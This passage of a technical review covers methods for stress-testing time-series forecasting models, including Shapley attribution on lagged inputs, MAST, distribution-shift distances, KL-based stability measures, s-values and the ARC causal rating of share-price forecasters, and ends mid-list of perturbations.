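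In reply, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the choice between interventional and conditional rankings depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and let each applicant set the top-ranked features to their average values. Predicted risk fell much faster when applicants followed the interventional ranking, because it picked features the model used. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 in that test, because it gave credit to informative genes that the fitted model had left out in favour of correlated ones.

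A test for bad data resembles the loan case, since a fault changes the numbers the model receives but not the world. The interventional version is the natural choice, but it faces a serious objection, which Chen and colleagues trace to earlier work by Frye and colleagues. Filling in hidden inputs from their ordinary distribution can create impossible data, such as 35°C at one station and −5°C at its neighbour. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots this for two correlated inputs, where the method has to run the model at points away from the training data and the output may be arbitrary. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes averaging only over combinations that resemble the data, as a compromise. This makes the values depend less on arbitrary behaviour elsewhere but also, as the paper acknowledges, makes them less causally accurate.

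The objection is strong if the aim is to explain forecasts made from clean data, but weaker in a robustness test, because real faults create impossible data too. For example, a share price might be recorded as zero between two prices of $100, and the tester wants to know how the model would respond. But a random pairing of ordinary temperatures is not a realistic fault. Attribution can help the tester decide which inputs to corrupt, but the test should use the faults expected in practice.

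In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude from a survey of the field that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and ask researchers to report the ones they make. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Why lagged values make this acute

Most inputs to a forecasting model are past values, or lags, of the same series, and neighbouring lags are often almost identical. For example, suppose values k days apart in a Gaussian series have a correlation of 0.99ᵏ, and a naive forecast repeats the last of 80 values. The first-order index is 1 for the last value, 0.98 for the one before it and still 0.20 for the oldest, although the forecast uses only the last value. The 80 indices add up to about 40. The total index of the last value is only 0.02,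 because the other 79 values almost determine it, even though a $10 error in that value alone would change the forecast by $10.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tests attribution on two models that agree on all real data. Each window holds two values, and the later one is always δ times the earlier one, so x₂ = δx₁. The models are

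f₁ = βx₂ and f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁).

The bracket in f₃ is zero on every real window, so both models give the same forecasts. The paper therefore requires a score of zero for x₁ in both. All eight methods it tested (four related to SHAP or similar perturbation methods and four based on derivatives) gave x₁ a non-zero score under f₃. The paper counts this as a failure because the scores reflect what the model does on data that never occur.

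However, the difference between these models matters for robustness. Let β = δ = 1 and γ = 5, and suppose both prices are $100, so both models forecast $100. If a clerk enters the earlier price as zero, f₁ still forecasts $100 but f₃ forecasts $600. A method that gave both models the same score would hide f₃'s severe weakness. The requirement makes sense for explaining forecasts on clean data, but a tester looking for fragility should reject it.

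Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026), in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, also avoid impossible windows. They replace one lag with a value predicted from the other lags by linear regression, and measure how much the forecast or its squared error changes. They tested this on an artificial series in which each value depends directly on the values one and three steps earlier, but not on the value two steps earlier. For both a classical statistical model and an LSTM network, lags 1 and 3 were the most relevant. This method measures how much a lag adds to what the other lags already provide. In the naive forecast above, the last value would get a small score because its neighbours predict it well, and the score would not reflect the harm from a typing error.

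### MAST: which series go with large errors

The methods so far identify which numbers in a single window matter. MAST (Meta-learning and data Augmentation for Stress Testing) uses thousands of series to identify characteristics that go with large forecast errors. Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models*, first tested it on 49,794 monthly series from three public collections. The forecasting model used LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict the next 12 months from the previous 12.

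MAST works in four steps:

1. Train the forecasting model and measure its percentage error on a later part of each series.
2. Summarise the earlier part of each series with statistical features, such as the strength of its trend.
3. Label a series as stressful if its error is above the 90th percentile, and create artificial examples of this rare class.
4. Train a second model, a classifier, to predict the label from the features.

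The classifier then estimates the chance of a large error before the outcome is known. Inácio and colleagues scored it by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen stressful series above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. SMOTE and ADASYN create artificial examples from the features of existing ones.

| Collection | Series | No artificial examples | SMOTE | ADASYN |
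|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | 1,428 | 0.516 | 0.678 | 0.728 |
| M4 | 48,000 | 0.566 | 0.709 | 0.713 |
| Tourism | 366 | 0.730 | 0.761 | 0.787 |

The classifier is clearly better than guessing, but it ranks more than a fifth of such pairs wrongly. The highest score is the least certain, because a tenth of the tourism collection is only about 37 series (own calculation). The classifier generally performed worse as the threshold for a large error rose, so the most extreme failures were the hardest to predict.

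*Mast* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, extends the tests to six datasets with 97,829 series. It adds two other kinds of stress, high uncertainty and "hubris", which is a large error with low stated uncertainty. Hubris is arguably the most dangerous of these, since users get no warning. The accompanying software paper, *MASTFM* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2025), reports that generating whole artificial series generally worked better than generating artificial features.

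On the M3 data, the most important feature for the classifier was linearity, which reflects how closely a series follows a straight-line trend. High linearity lowered the predicted chance of a large error. Inácio and colleagues suggest that the forecasting model may perform poorly on series with low linearity. In their software paper, they state more firmly that the model in their example performs poorly on series with low trend and linearity, although they also describe the patterns the classifier learns as ones that "might be correlated to stress".

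An association between low linearity and forecast errors can support a warning system, whether or not low linearity causes the errors. If new series resemble the old ones, a firm can send those with a high predicted risk of error to a human forecaster. Developers can also use the association to decide where to look for weaknesses.

This analysis cannot show that low linearity causes the errors. Series with little trend may also be noisier or shorter, and either of these could cause the errors instead. The Shapley values do not settle this, because they explain the classifier and not the forecasting model. A large error also does not prove that the forecasting model is fragile, since some series are hard for any model to forecast. Comparing the forecasting model's errors with those of a simple method on the same series would help separate these explanations.

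Testing a causal claim about linearity requires changing the linearity while keeping everything else as similar as possible. *EXPRTS* (2024) moves toward this kind of test with a tool that transforms chosen characteristics of a series so users can see how a forecasting model responds. Jander and colleagues go further by changing the parameters of artificial generators.

### Testing for a missing predictor

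All these methods examine inputs the model already has. In *Assessing Sensitivity of Machine Learning Predictions*, Bargagli-Stoffi, De Beckker and colleagues (2021) ask how much the predictions would change if the model had one more informative input. They generate an artificial predictor that has a chosen correlation with the outcome and none with the existing predictors. They fit the model with and without it on many resampled datasets, and compare the individual predictions and the overall error. In another version, the new predictor is also correlated with the most important existing ones, as would be common in practice.

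Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues tested how adding an artificial predictor affected a model of financial literacy scores in Belgium. They trained the model on 5,675 students in Flanders and Brussels to predict the missing scores of 3,976 students in Wallonia. The original model explained about 73 percent of the variance in cross-validation, and the artificial predictor made no significant difference to its predictions or performance. They take this as a sign that the model already had enough information.

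How reassuring this is depends on the chosen correlation. In a linear model, adding a predictor that is uncorrelated with the others raises the explained share of variance by the square of its correlation with the outcome, so a correlation of 0.3 would raise that share from 73 to 82 percent (own calculation). The test refits the model each time, so it measures the value of collecting another variable, not how well a finished model would perform if an unrecorded influence changed after deployment.

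## Measuring how large a shift in the data a model can bear

Testers have two main statistical ways to judge the danger of a distribution shift. They can measure how far the new data lie from the old and treat a large distance as a warning, or they can look for the smallest change in the distribution of the old data that would push the model's error past a chosen limit. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluation methods by the data they need. Measuring distance requires new inputs but not their outcomes, so it could give a warning before anyone knows the model's errors. Searching for the smallest harmful change requires no new data.

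### Distances between old and new data

Three simple measures compare two sets of readings. The mean difference is the gap between the two averages. To get the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the tester finds the share of readings at or below each possible value in both sets, and takes the largest gap between the two shares. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average amount by which readings have to move to turn one set into the other. For two sets of n readings, the tester sorts both and averages the gaps:

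W₁ = (1/n) Σ |x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎|,

where x₍ᵢ₎ and y₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th smallest readings. Suppose the old prices are $98, $100 and $102, in that order:

| New prices | Mean difference | KS | Wasserstein-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108, 110, 112 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 90, 100, 110 | 0 | 0.33 | 5.33 |
| 102, 98, 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row contains the old prices in a different order. All three measures are zero, although a forecasting model depends heavily on order.

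### Large shifts that did no harm

*Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) tests whether these measures identify the shifts that worsen the forecasts of two foundation models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM. It uses two datasets of traffic speeds (METR-LA and PEMS-BAY) and one of vehicle counts (LargeST-SD), with 1,248 road sensors in all. The models forecast each sensor's next 12 readings from its last 512. On each dataset, the paper compares weekdays with weekends, rush hours with off-peak hours, and most of the sensors with a group in another place, which gives nine settings. The table shows how much the mean absolute error changed in each.

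| Dataset | Shift | Wasserstein-1 | Chronos-2 | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Weekend | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| METR-LA | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| METR-LA | Other sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| PEMS-BAY | Weekend | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| PEMS-BAY | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| PEMS-BAY | Other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| LargeST-SD | Weekend | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
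| LargeST-SD | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| LargeST-SD | Other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

The distances are in miles per hour or vehicles per 15 minutes, so they are comparable only within a dataset. In seven of the nine settings, neither model got worse. The off-peak shift had the largest distance in every dataset, and both models improved under it by at least 28 percent. The worst result, a 29 percent rise in Chronos-2's error, came on LargeST-SD weekends, which had the smallest distance in that dataset. The KS statistic and the mean difference were also lowest for those weekends. One of the seven results is fragile, because grouping the LargeST-SD sensors differently made performance worse instead of better.

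The rank correlation between distance and change in error was −0.47 across the nine settings (p = 0.20). It was negative partly because of how error was measured. Off-peak roads carry fewer vehicles, so the same percentage error amounts to fewer vehicles. Chronos-2's error on LargeST-SD fell by a third off-peak when counted in vehicles, but rose by 63 percent relative to the flow. Bishi and colleagues also measured how much accuracy each model lost relative to a plain historical average, which allows for some periods being harder to forecast than others. The correlation was then 0.02. With only nine settings, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.7 and 0.7 (own calculation). The study therefore can't show that distance is useless in general, but it documents one serious failure that all three measures missed.

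That failure happened almost entirely on Saturdays, when Chronos-2's error was 67 percent higher than on weekdays. On Sundays it was only 2 percent higher. A likely reason is that the history is too short to include the previous weekend. In LargeST-SD, 512 readings cover 128 hours, so after 8 a.m. on a Saturday the window goes back no further than Monday (own calculation). By Sunday it includes Saturday's readings.

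Weekends are not inherently hard to forecast. Graph WaveNet, which was trained on this dataset, including weekends, had a lower error on weekends (16.2 vehicles) than over the whole test period (18.5). Even the historical average (21.6) beat TimesFM (23.8) and Chronos-2 (26.1) on weekends. Adapting Chronos-2 to each window as it arrived raised its weekend error to 27.8. Using Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average on weekends worked better and required knowing only the day of the week.

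### Why a model can ignore level and scale

Chronos-2 standardises every window before it makes a forecast. Let m(x) and s(x) be the mean and standard deviation of a window x, and let g be the network that works on the standardised values. The forecast is

f(x) = s(x) · g((x − m(x)) / s(x)) + m(x).

Now multiply every reading by a positive number a and add b. The mean becomes a·m(x) + b and the standard deviation becomes a·s(x), so the standardised window is

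(ax + b − a·m(x) − b) / (a·s(x)) = (x − m(x)) / s(x).

This is the same as before, so g returns the same output and

f(ax + b) = a·s(x)·g((x − m(x)) / s(x)) + a·m(x) + b = a·f(x) + b.

A forecasting model f is affine equivariant if changing its input from x to ax + b, with a > 0, changes its forecast from f(x) to a·f(x) + b. If the outcome also changes from y to ay + b, the absolute error changes from |f(x) − y| to a·|f(x) − y|. Adding 1,000 vehicles to every traffic reading and outcome therefore produces a Wasserstein distance of 1,000 and no change in error. Halving the traffic also produces a large distance, but it halves the absolute error.

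Bishi and colleagues checked this on the released models. When they doubled the values in a window, Chronos-2's forecasts doubled exactly. Adding 1,000 to the values changed its error by 0.78 percent, which they attribute to rounding in low-precision arithmetic. TimesFM standardises slightly differently, and its deviations were below one part in a million.

The proof applies only if the whole window and the future change together. Standardisation doesn't remove a jump halfway through the window, which is why foundation models could still fail badly under the regime changes in *TS-Fault*.

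Equivariance explains how a large distance can be harmless, but the harm at small distances needs another explanation. Bishi and colleagues removed level and scale from the data before measuring the distance, and the correlation across all 18 pairs of model and setting was still negative, at −0.56, so level and scale are not the only problem. A more plausible cause of the Saturday failure is that the distance does not take time order into account. Saturday's traffic can contain much the same counts as Friday's at different hours, so a model that relies on Friday's hourly pattern will forecast badly even though the measured distance is small.

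### When distance does predict loss

Distance did better in a comparison of separate datasets. Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance*, took 30 public datasets, scaled the values to lie between 0 and 1, and drew 20,000 windows of 48 steps from each. They summarised each dataset by the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of its windows, and measured the Wasserstein distance between the Gaussian distributions with those parameters:

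d² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

The first term compares the average windows, and the second compares how the values vary and move together. The team trained the models Lag-Llama and PatchTST on one dataset at a time and tested them on all 30. The correlation between distance and loss was above 0.60 when the training data were traffic or electricity readings.

That figure comes from two training datasets chosen as representative, and the correlation was negative for Lag-Llama trained on hourly Uber trips. The 30 test datasets also include the training dataset itself and other versions of the same data, which are easy cases with a small distance and a low loss.

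Both studies can still be right. Bishi and colleagues suggest that level and scale contribute more to distances between datasets than within one. This can only be part of the explanation, because Chen and colleagues had already rescaled their data, and a model that standardises its windows ignores differences in level and scale both between datasets and within one. Their distance also differs because it uses the covariance matrix, which records how each step in a window relates to the others, so it responds to the order of the values.

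Separate datasets also differ in many ways. Electricity use and exchange rates have different cycles, noise and sampling intervals, so almost any measure of distance between them will reflect a difference that affects the forecast. Weekday and weekend readings from the same sensors differ in fewer ways, and a distance measure can fail to reflect the one that affects the forecast. A relation that holds between groups need not hold within a group. For example, large dogs die younger than small dogs, even though larger species of mammal tend to live longer than smaller ones.

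Researchers have not agreed on one distance measure. *TSDS-Toolbox* (2026) packages the Gaussian version with several alternatives, and *DISC* (2026) compares ten measures to test whether their usefulness depends on the model and the task. On present evidence, distance is more useful for choosing training data from other sources than for warning someone who operates a finished model.

### The smallest harmful shift

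None of these distances takes account of the model's errors. A stability measure starts from them. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define stability as the size of the smallest shift that raises the average error to an unacceptable level. Let P be the distribution of the test data, R the model's error and y the limit. Then

I = min D(Q‖P) over all distributions Q with E_Q[R] ≥ y,

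where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(Q‖P) = Σ q ln(q / p),

and p and q are the probabilities of each case under P and Q. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A higher I means a more stable model.

Suppose 10 percent of a model's forecasts fail, in the sense that they miss by more than some fixed amount, and the user's limit is 30 percent. The smallest harmful shift triples the share of failures and reduces the share of successes from 90 to 70 percent:

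0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) = 0.330 − 0.176 = 0.154 nats.

If only 5 percent of forecasts fail, the same limit requires a larger shift:

0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.95) = 0.538 − 0.214 = 0.324 nats.

One way to picture the size of these shifts is by the number of forecasts needed to detect them. If the failure rate rose from 10 to 30 percent, about 30 independent forecasts would typically be enough to favour the new rate over the old by 100 to 1. For a rise from 5 to 30 percent, about 14 would be enough.

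Namkoong and colleagues argue that users find it easier to name an acceptable error than a plausible size of shift. This is an advantage when comparing models, but to decide whether 0.154 nats is safe, a user still has to know how large shifts tend to be.

With yes-or-no failures, the measure also adds nothing to the failure rate, because two models with the same rate have the same stability at any given limit. It becomes informative when errors vary in size, or when the tester restricts what can change. Suppose one day in ten is stormy. Model G fails on 10 percent of days in any weather, while model H fails on 5 percent of calm days and 55 percent of stormy ones. Both fail on 10 percent of days overall. If only the weather can change, G never reaches the limit of 30 percent. H reaches it when half of all days are stormy, which is a shift of

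0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.511 nats.

Namkoong and colleagues used this restricted form on three models that predict whether a low-income American has recently visited a doctor. They trained the models on survey data from 2015 and allowed shifts in only ten variables, such as employment and years of education.

| Model | Test error | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 14.87% | 0.638 |
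| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 |

On surveys from later years, LightGBM became much less accurate, while random forest and logistic regression largely kept their accuracy. The measure had identified LightGBM as the most fragile model, which the test errors had not, although a random guess would be right one time in three. The measure was less reliable for random forest, which it placed near LightGBM but which did about as well as logistic regression in later years.

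### The s-value

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, put the same idea on a scale from 0 to 1. They ask how small a shift could bring a statistic θ, such as the difference between two models' average errors, to zero:

s = max e^(−D(Q‖P)) over all distributions Q with θ(Q) = 0.

An s-value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough, and 0 means that no reweighting of the data would be enough. As a rule of thumb, they treat values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, though they note that the threshold should depend on the shifts a user expects. If θ is the failure rate minus 30 percent and only the weather can change, model G has an s-value of 0 and model H has an s-value of e^(−0.511) = 0.60, which is right on the threshold.

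For a Gaussian quantity with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the s-value of the mean is e^(−μ²/2σ²). Suppose one model's error is $1 lower than another's on average, and the daily difference has a standard deviation of $2. The s-value is then e^(−1/8) = 0.88. Over 10,000 independent days, the $1 advantage would be 50 times its standard error, so it would be beyond doubt for days of the same kind. But a modest change in the mix of days could still reverse the advantage, and collecting more data would not make it more stable.

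The s-value can also miss an estimate's dependence on a single data point, as one of Gupta and Rothenhäusler's examples shows. Anscombe's quartet is a set of four small datasets that all give a regression slope of 0.5. Their s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. In the fourth dataset, ten of the eleven points have the same x, and one distant point determines the slope. If that point were recorded incorrectly, the slope would be meaningless, but the s-value of 0 indicates perfect stability because no reweighting of the points brings the slope to zero.

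### How much data the estimate needs

To estimate stability from n observed errors R₁, …, Rₙ, the tester does not have to search through all possible distributions. The problem reduces to a search for a single number λ:

Î = max over λ of [λy − ln((1/n) Σ e^(λRᵢ))].

The worst distribution weights each case in proportion to e^(λR), where R is the case's error, so cases with large errors count for more. As the limit y rises, so does λ, and the estimate depends increasingly on a few extreme errors that a sample may not contain. If y is above the largest observed error, the estimate is infinite, even if the model is fragile.

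Namkoong and colleagues prove that estimating stability takes more data when the limit is high. Suppose errors follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $1. For limits below about $2, the uncertainty of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. For a limit of $4, it shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 16 times as much. No estimator avoids this slower rate across distributions with similar tails. The proof constructs two distributions with different stabilities that differ mainly in their very large errors, so they are hard to tell apart from a sample of ordinary size. The theorem assumes independent errors, but forecasts from overlapping windows share most of their data, so a forecaster will usually need more forecasts than the formula implies.

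### Combining corrupted data and reweighted groups

KL divergence compares how often things happen, so it cannot describe a typing error that never occurred in the test data. If none of the test windows contains a price of zero, any distribution that includes such windows is infinitely far away. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, therefore allow two kinds of change at once, using optimal transport, the theory behind the Wasserstein distance. The tester can alter the contents of a data point and can also change its weight. Turning a point ẑ with weight 1 into a point z with weight w costs

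θ₁ · w · d(z, ẑ) + θ₂ · (w ln w − w + 1),

where d is the squared distance between the inputs. The outcome stays fixed. The stability is the lowest average cost at which the weighted average error reaches the limit. If θ₁ is infinite, no data point can change and the measure reduces to the KL version. If θ₂ is infinite, only corruption remains.

In the example with 10 percent failures and a limit of 30 percent, reaching the limit by reweighting alone takes a shift of size 0.154 θ₂. Suppose 20 percent of the windows give good forecasts but lie at a squared distance of 0.5 from a window that fails. Corrupting them takes a shift of size 0.2 × 0.5 × θ₁ = 0.10 θ₁. With both parameters at 1, corruption is the smaller shift, and a mixture may be smaller still. Raising θ₁ to 2 makes reweighting smaller than corruption.

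The choice of parameters can also change which model looks best. Blanchet and colleagues compared neural networks that predict income from US survey data. The most stable network was one trained on deliberately corrupted inputs when the measure emphasised corruption, but one trained to give extra weight to large errors when it emphasised reweighting. There is no natural way to equate an amount of corruption with an amount of reweighting, so the tester has to decide how much each matters.

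For neural networks, finding the smallest corruption of the data that makes the model fail is as hard as finding the strongest adversarial attack. If the search misses that corruption, the result overstates the model's stability.

### Letting only part of the distribution change

A worst case that can change everything at once may be one that nobody expects. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the evaluator say which part of the data may change. The evaluator chooses immutable variables Z, whose distribution stays the same, and mutable variables W, whose distribution given Z may change. The remaining variables V depend on W and Z as before. The data follow

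P(V | W, Z) · P(W | Z) · P(Z),

and only the middle factor changes. The evaluator also chooses a share of the data, such as half. The method then finds the subsample of that size with the highest average error, while keeping the distribution of Z the same as in the full data. The stability measure fixes the error and finds the shift, whereas this test fixes the size of the shift and finds the error.

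Here are invented errors for a model that forecasts electricity demand. Half the days are mild and half are cold, and schools close more often in cold weather.

| | Schools open | Schools closed |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2% error (90% of mild days) | 4% error (10% of mild days) |
| Cold | 6% error (70% of cold days) | 10% error (30% of cold days) |

The average error is 4.7 percent. If every variable can change, the worst half of the days is the cold half, with an error of 7.2 percent, so we learn little about schools from it. If instead the weather is immutable and school closures are mutable, the worst subsample has to contain half of the mild days and half of the cold ones. It includes every day with closed schools, and other days make up the rest. Schools are then closed on 20 percent of its mild days and 60 percent of its cold days, and the average error is (2.4 + 8.4)/2 = 5.4 percent.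 Doubling the rate of closures in each kind of weather therefore adds 0.7 percentage points to the error.

When there are too many variables to read the answer from a table, Subbaswamy and colleagues fit one model that predicts the error from W and Z, and another that finds the cut-off for the worst cases at each value of Z. They fit both on separate parts of the data and correct for inaccuracies in the models, which gives valid confidence intervals under stated conditions. The intervals widen as the subsample shrinks.

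One test of the method used a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The mutable variable was whether doctors ordered a certain laboratory test, and the immutable variables were the patients' demographics and disease status. Doctors ordered the test for 11 percent of patients at Hospital A and 23 percent at Hospital B. Using only data from Hospital A, the method found that the worst 39 percent of cases had a test rate of 23 percent, and estimated the model's accuracy on them. The model's actual accuracy at Hospital B was almost the same. This agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of hospitals in the same network with similar patients. A worst-case estimate is also a lower limit on accuracy, so a close match means the real change happened to be nearly as bad as possible.

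Choosing Z and W requires knowing how the data arise. Suppose a government plans to close schools one extra day a week and wants to know how much worse the demand forecasts would become. Some past closures fell on public holidays, when factories were closed too. If Z leaves out holidays, the worst subsample will contain too many of them, and the method will count errors caused by the factory closures as effects of the school closures. Predicting the effect of the plan requires a Z with enough variables to adjust for the confounders of school closures and whatever the closures affect, and the data alone cannot confirm that Z has them. If it does, changing P(W | Z) amounts to changing one causal mechanism in the data-generating process.

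The data must also contain examples of the conditions in question. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that records from an emergency department cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care, because some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department. Similarly, a demand forecaster's records can be used to estimate performance under more frequent school closures only if they include closures in each kind of weather.

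## A rating method built on a causal graph

Researchers at the University of South Carolina, later joined by J.P. Morgan AI Research, have built a robustness test around a causal graph. They list the variables that could affect a model's error, draw an arrow for each possible effect, and test each effect with a different score. The method needs a model's forecasts but not its code or training data. It began as a test for bias in programs that classify the sentiment of a text, was extended to share price forecasts in 2024, and is now called ARC (AI Rating through Causality).

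### Origin in sentiment analysis

A sentiment analysis system scores how positive or negative a text is. In *Rating Sentiment Analysis Systems for Bias through a Causal Lens*, Lakkaraju, Srivastava and Valtorta (2023) tested whether these scores depend on the gender or race of the person in the sentence. They filled templates with a person and an emotion word, pairing "grim" with a boy in one sentence and a girl in another. Both sentences should get the same score, because only the emotion word should affect it.

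A third link appears if the test data pair some people with happier words than others. The person is then a confounder, because gender or race affects both the choice of word and, in a biased system, the score. Lakkaraju and colleagues created this situation on purpose. In one group of datasets, 90 percent of the sentences about European men had positive words, and 90 percent of those about African-American women had negative ones. They then applied the adjustment formula from the example of the gritted roads and measured how far it moved the average score S for each kind of emotion word w:

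DIE% = |E[S | do(W = w)] − E[S | W = w]| / |E[S | W = w]| × 100.

DIE stands for deconfounding impact estimation. The formula divides by the observed average, so the result is a percentage of that average. For comparison, the team built a deliberately biased system that gives 1 to every sentence about a woman or girl and −1 to all others. In one dataset, its average score for positive words was −0.55 before adjustment and 0.03 after it, which gives a DIE% of 105.

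The percentage is undefined when the observed average is zero, because the formula divides by that average. One neural network's average moved from 0 to 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the team gave the network the worst rating as a precaution.

In 2024, Lakkaraju and colleagues adapted the method to five forecasting models and concluded that models given a picture of the data as well as the numbers can be more robust. In *Creating a Causally Grounded Rating Method for Assessing the Robustness* (2025), Lakkaraju, Kaur and colleagues extended the experiment to eleven systems and published the raw scores, so readers can check the conclusions.

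### The graph for share prices

The forecasting graph has three variables. The sensitive attribute Z is the company whose shares the model forecasts, or that company's industry. The perturbation P is 0 for clean data and 1 to 6 for different kinds of damage. The outcome Rᵐᵃˣ is the largest residual over the 20 forecast days. The team chose the largest residual to show each model's worst error.

| Arrow | Meaning | Score |
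|---|---|---|
| Z → Rᵐᵃˣ | Errors differ between companies or industries | WRS |
| P → Rᵐᵃˣ | Damage to the data changes the error | APE |
| Z → P | Some companies' data suffer damage more often | PIE%, together with Z → Rᵐᵃˣ |

Whether there is an arrow from Z to P depends on the data, not the model. If there is one and errors also differ between companies, Z is a confounder, and simply comparing damaged and clean windows gives the wrong answer.

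In *ARC*, Lakkaraju, Valluru and colleagues count all three scores as measures of robustness. If robustness means keeping accuracy when the inputs change, only APE measures it directly. WRS measures whether a model's errors are similar across groups, and PIE% measures how misleading the unadjusted comparison would have been.

The outcome variable also has a weakness, because residuals keep their sign in the paper's formula. Under the formula as written, a forecast that is $30 too low on all 20 days has a maximum residual of −$30, which counts as smaller than an error of +$1. This could matter when a price is entered as zero, which may well pull the forecast down.

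### The weighted rejection score

The weighted rejection score (WRS) tests whether the average outcome differs between groups. For each pair of groups, the tester computes Student's t,

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m is the mean of the maximum residuals in a group, s their standard deviation and n the number of windows. A large t means that the gap is large compared with the uncertainty in the two means. The tester compares t with the critical values for three confidence levels and counts how many pairs exceed each one:

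WRS = Σ wᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the number of pairs with a significant difference at level i and wᵢ is the weight for that level. The stated weights are 1 for 95 percent confidence, 0.8 for the middle level (70 percent in one place and 75 in another) and 0.6 for 60 percent. A pair that passes the strictest test also passes the other two, so it adds all three weights.

The experiment's three industries make three pairs, and the two companies in each industry make three more pairs for a separate company score. The maximum for either score should therefore be 3 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.6) = 7.2, but the highest published score is 6.9. A middle weight of 0.7 instead of 0.8 would give 6.9, and it also fits almost all the other published values, such as 5.9, 4.6 and 2.6 (own calculation). The sentiment experiment has the same discrepancy, since its biased system showed ten significant differences at all three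 levels, which should give 24, but its published score is 23. The discrepancy has little effect on the comparisons, because the tables appear to use the same weights throughout.

The 60 percent level is lenient. If two groups have the same true average, the test will still show a difference 40 percent of the time. A model with no real differences between groups would therefore have an average WRS of about 1.5, not 0 (own calculation).

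### The average perturbation effect and matching

The average perturbation effect (APE) is the average treatment effect with damage as the treatment:

APE = |E[Rᵐᵃˣ | do(P = i)] − E[Rᵐᵃˣ | do(P = 0)]|.

The team estimates the treatment effect by propensity score matching. The propensity score is the probability that a case receives the treatment given its confounders, which here means the probability that a window is damaged given the company or industry. The team pairs each window with one that has nearly the same score but the opposite treatment, then averages the differences in outcome within the pairs.

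Here are invented average maximum residuals for two companies:

| | Clean | Damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | $20 (30 windows) | $24 (60 windows) |
| Company B | $2 (45 windows) | $3 (45 windows) |

The average error is $15 for all damaged windows and $9.20 for all clean ones, so damage seems to add $5.80. Part of this gap exists because company A has larger errors and makes up a larger share of the damaged windows than of the clean ones. The propensity score is 2/3 for A and 1/2 for B, so matching compares A's windows with each other and B's with each other. The difference between damaged and clean windows is $4 for A and $1 for B. Each company has 90 windows, so the two differences count equally and the matched APE is $2.50.

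With only one confounder, the tester could compare windows from the same company. Propensity scores are more useful when there are many confounders, because few cases will have the same values for all of them. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved in 1983 that matching on this single number is enough, provided it takes every confounder into account. Lakkaraju and colleagues chose matching over the linear regression of their earlier work because matching does not assume a straight-line relationship and can handle several kinds of perturbation. For treatments that vary continuously, ARC uses G-computation instead. This method fits a model that predicts the outcome from the treatment and the confounders, predicts each case's outcome at two levels of treatment, and averages the differences.

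### PIE% is not a percentage

The third score measures how much matching changes the estimate:

PIE% = | |APEₒ| − |APEₘ| | × 100,

where APEₒ is the effect before matching and APEₘ the effect after it. In the invented example, this is (5.80 − 2.50) × 100 = 330. Unlike DIE%, the formula does not divide by anything, so 330 is not a percentage. The residuals are in dollars, and multiplying by 100 turns them into cents. Matching moved the estimate by 330 cents. If the tester had recorded the same prices in cents, PIE% would be 33,000.

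PIE% also depends on how the tester samples the data. Suppose company A had 72 damaged windows and 18 clean ones, with the same errors as before. The unadjusted effect would rise to $8.78, the matched effect would stay at $2.50, and PIE% would almost double to 628, even though the model had not changed. Testers can therefore use PIE% to compare models tested on the same samples, but a value from one experiment has no clear meaning in another.

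### The stock experiment

Lakkaraju and colleagues used daily share prices from 28 March 2023 to 22 April 2024 for six companies: Meta and Google in technology, Pfizer and Merck in pharmaceuticals, and Wells Fargo and Citigroup in banking. The team applied six perturbations:

- P1 sets every 80th price to zero.
- P2 halves every 80th price.
- P3 removes every 80th price.
- P4 turns the centre pixel of the input image black.
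- P5 increases the colour saturation of the image tenfold.
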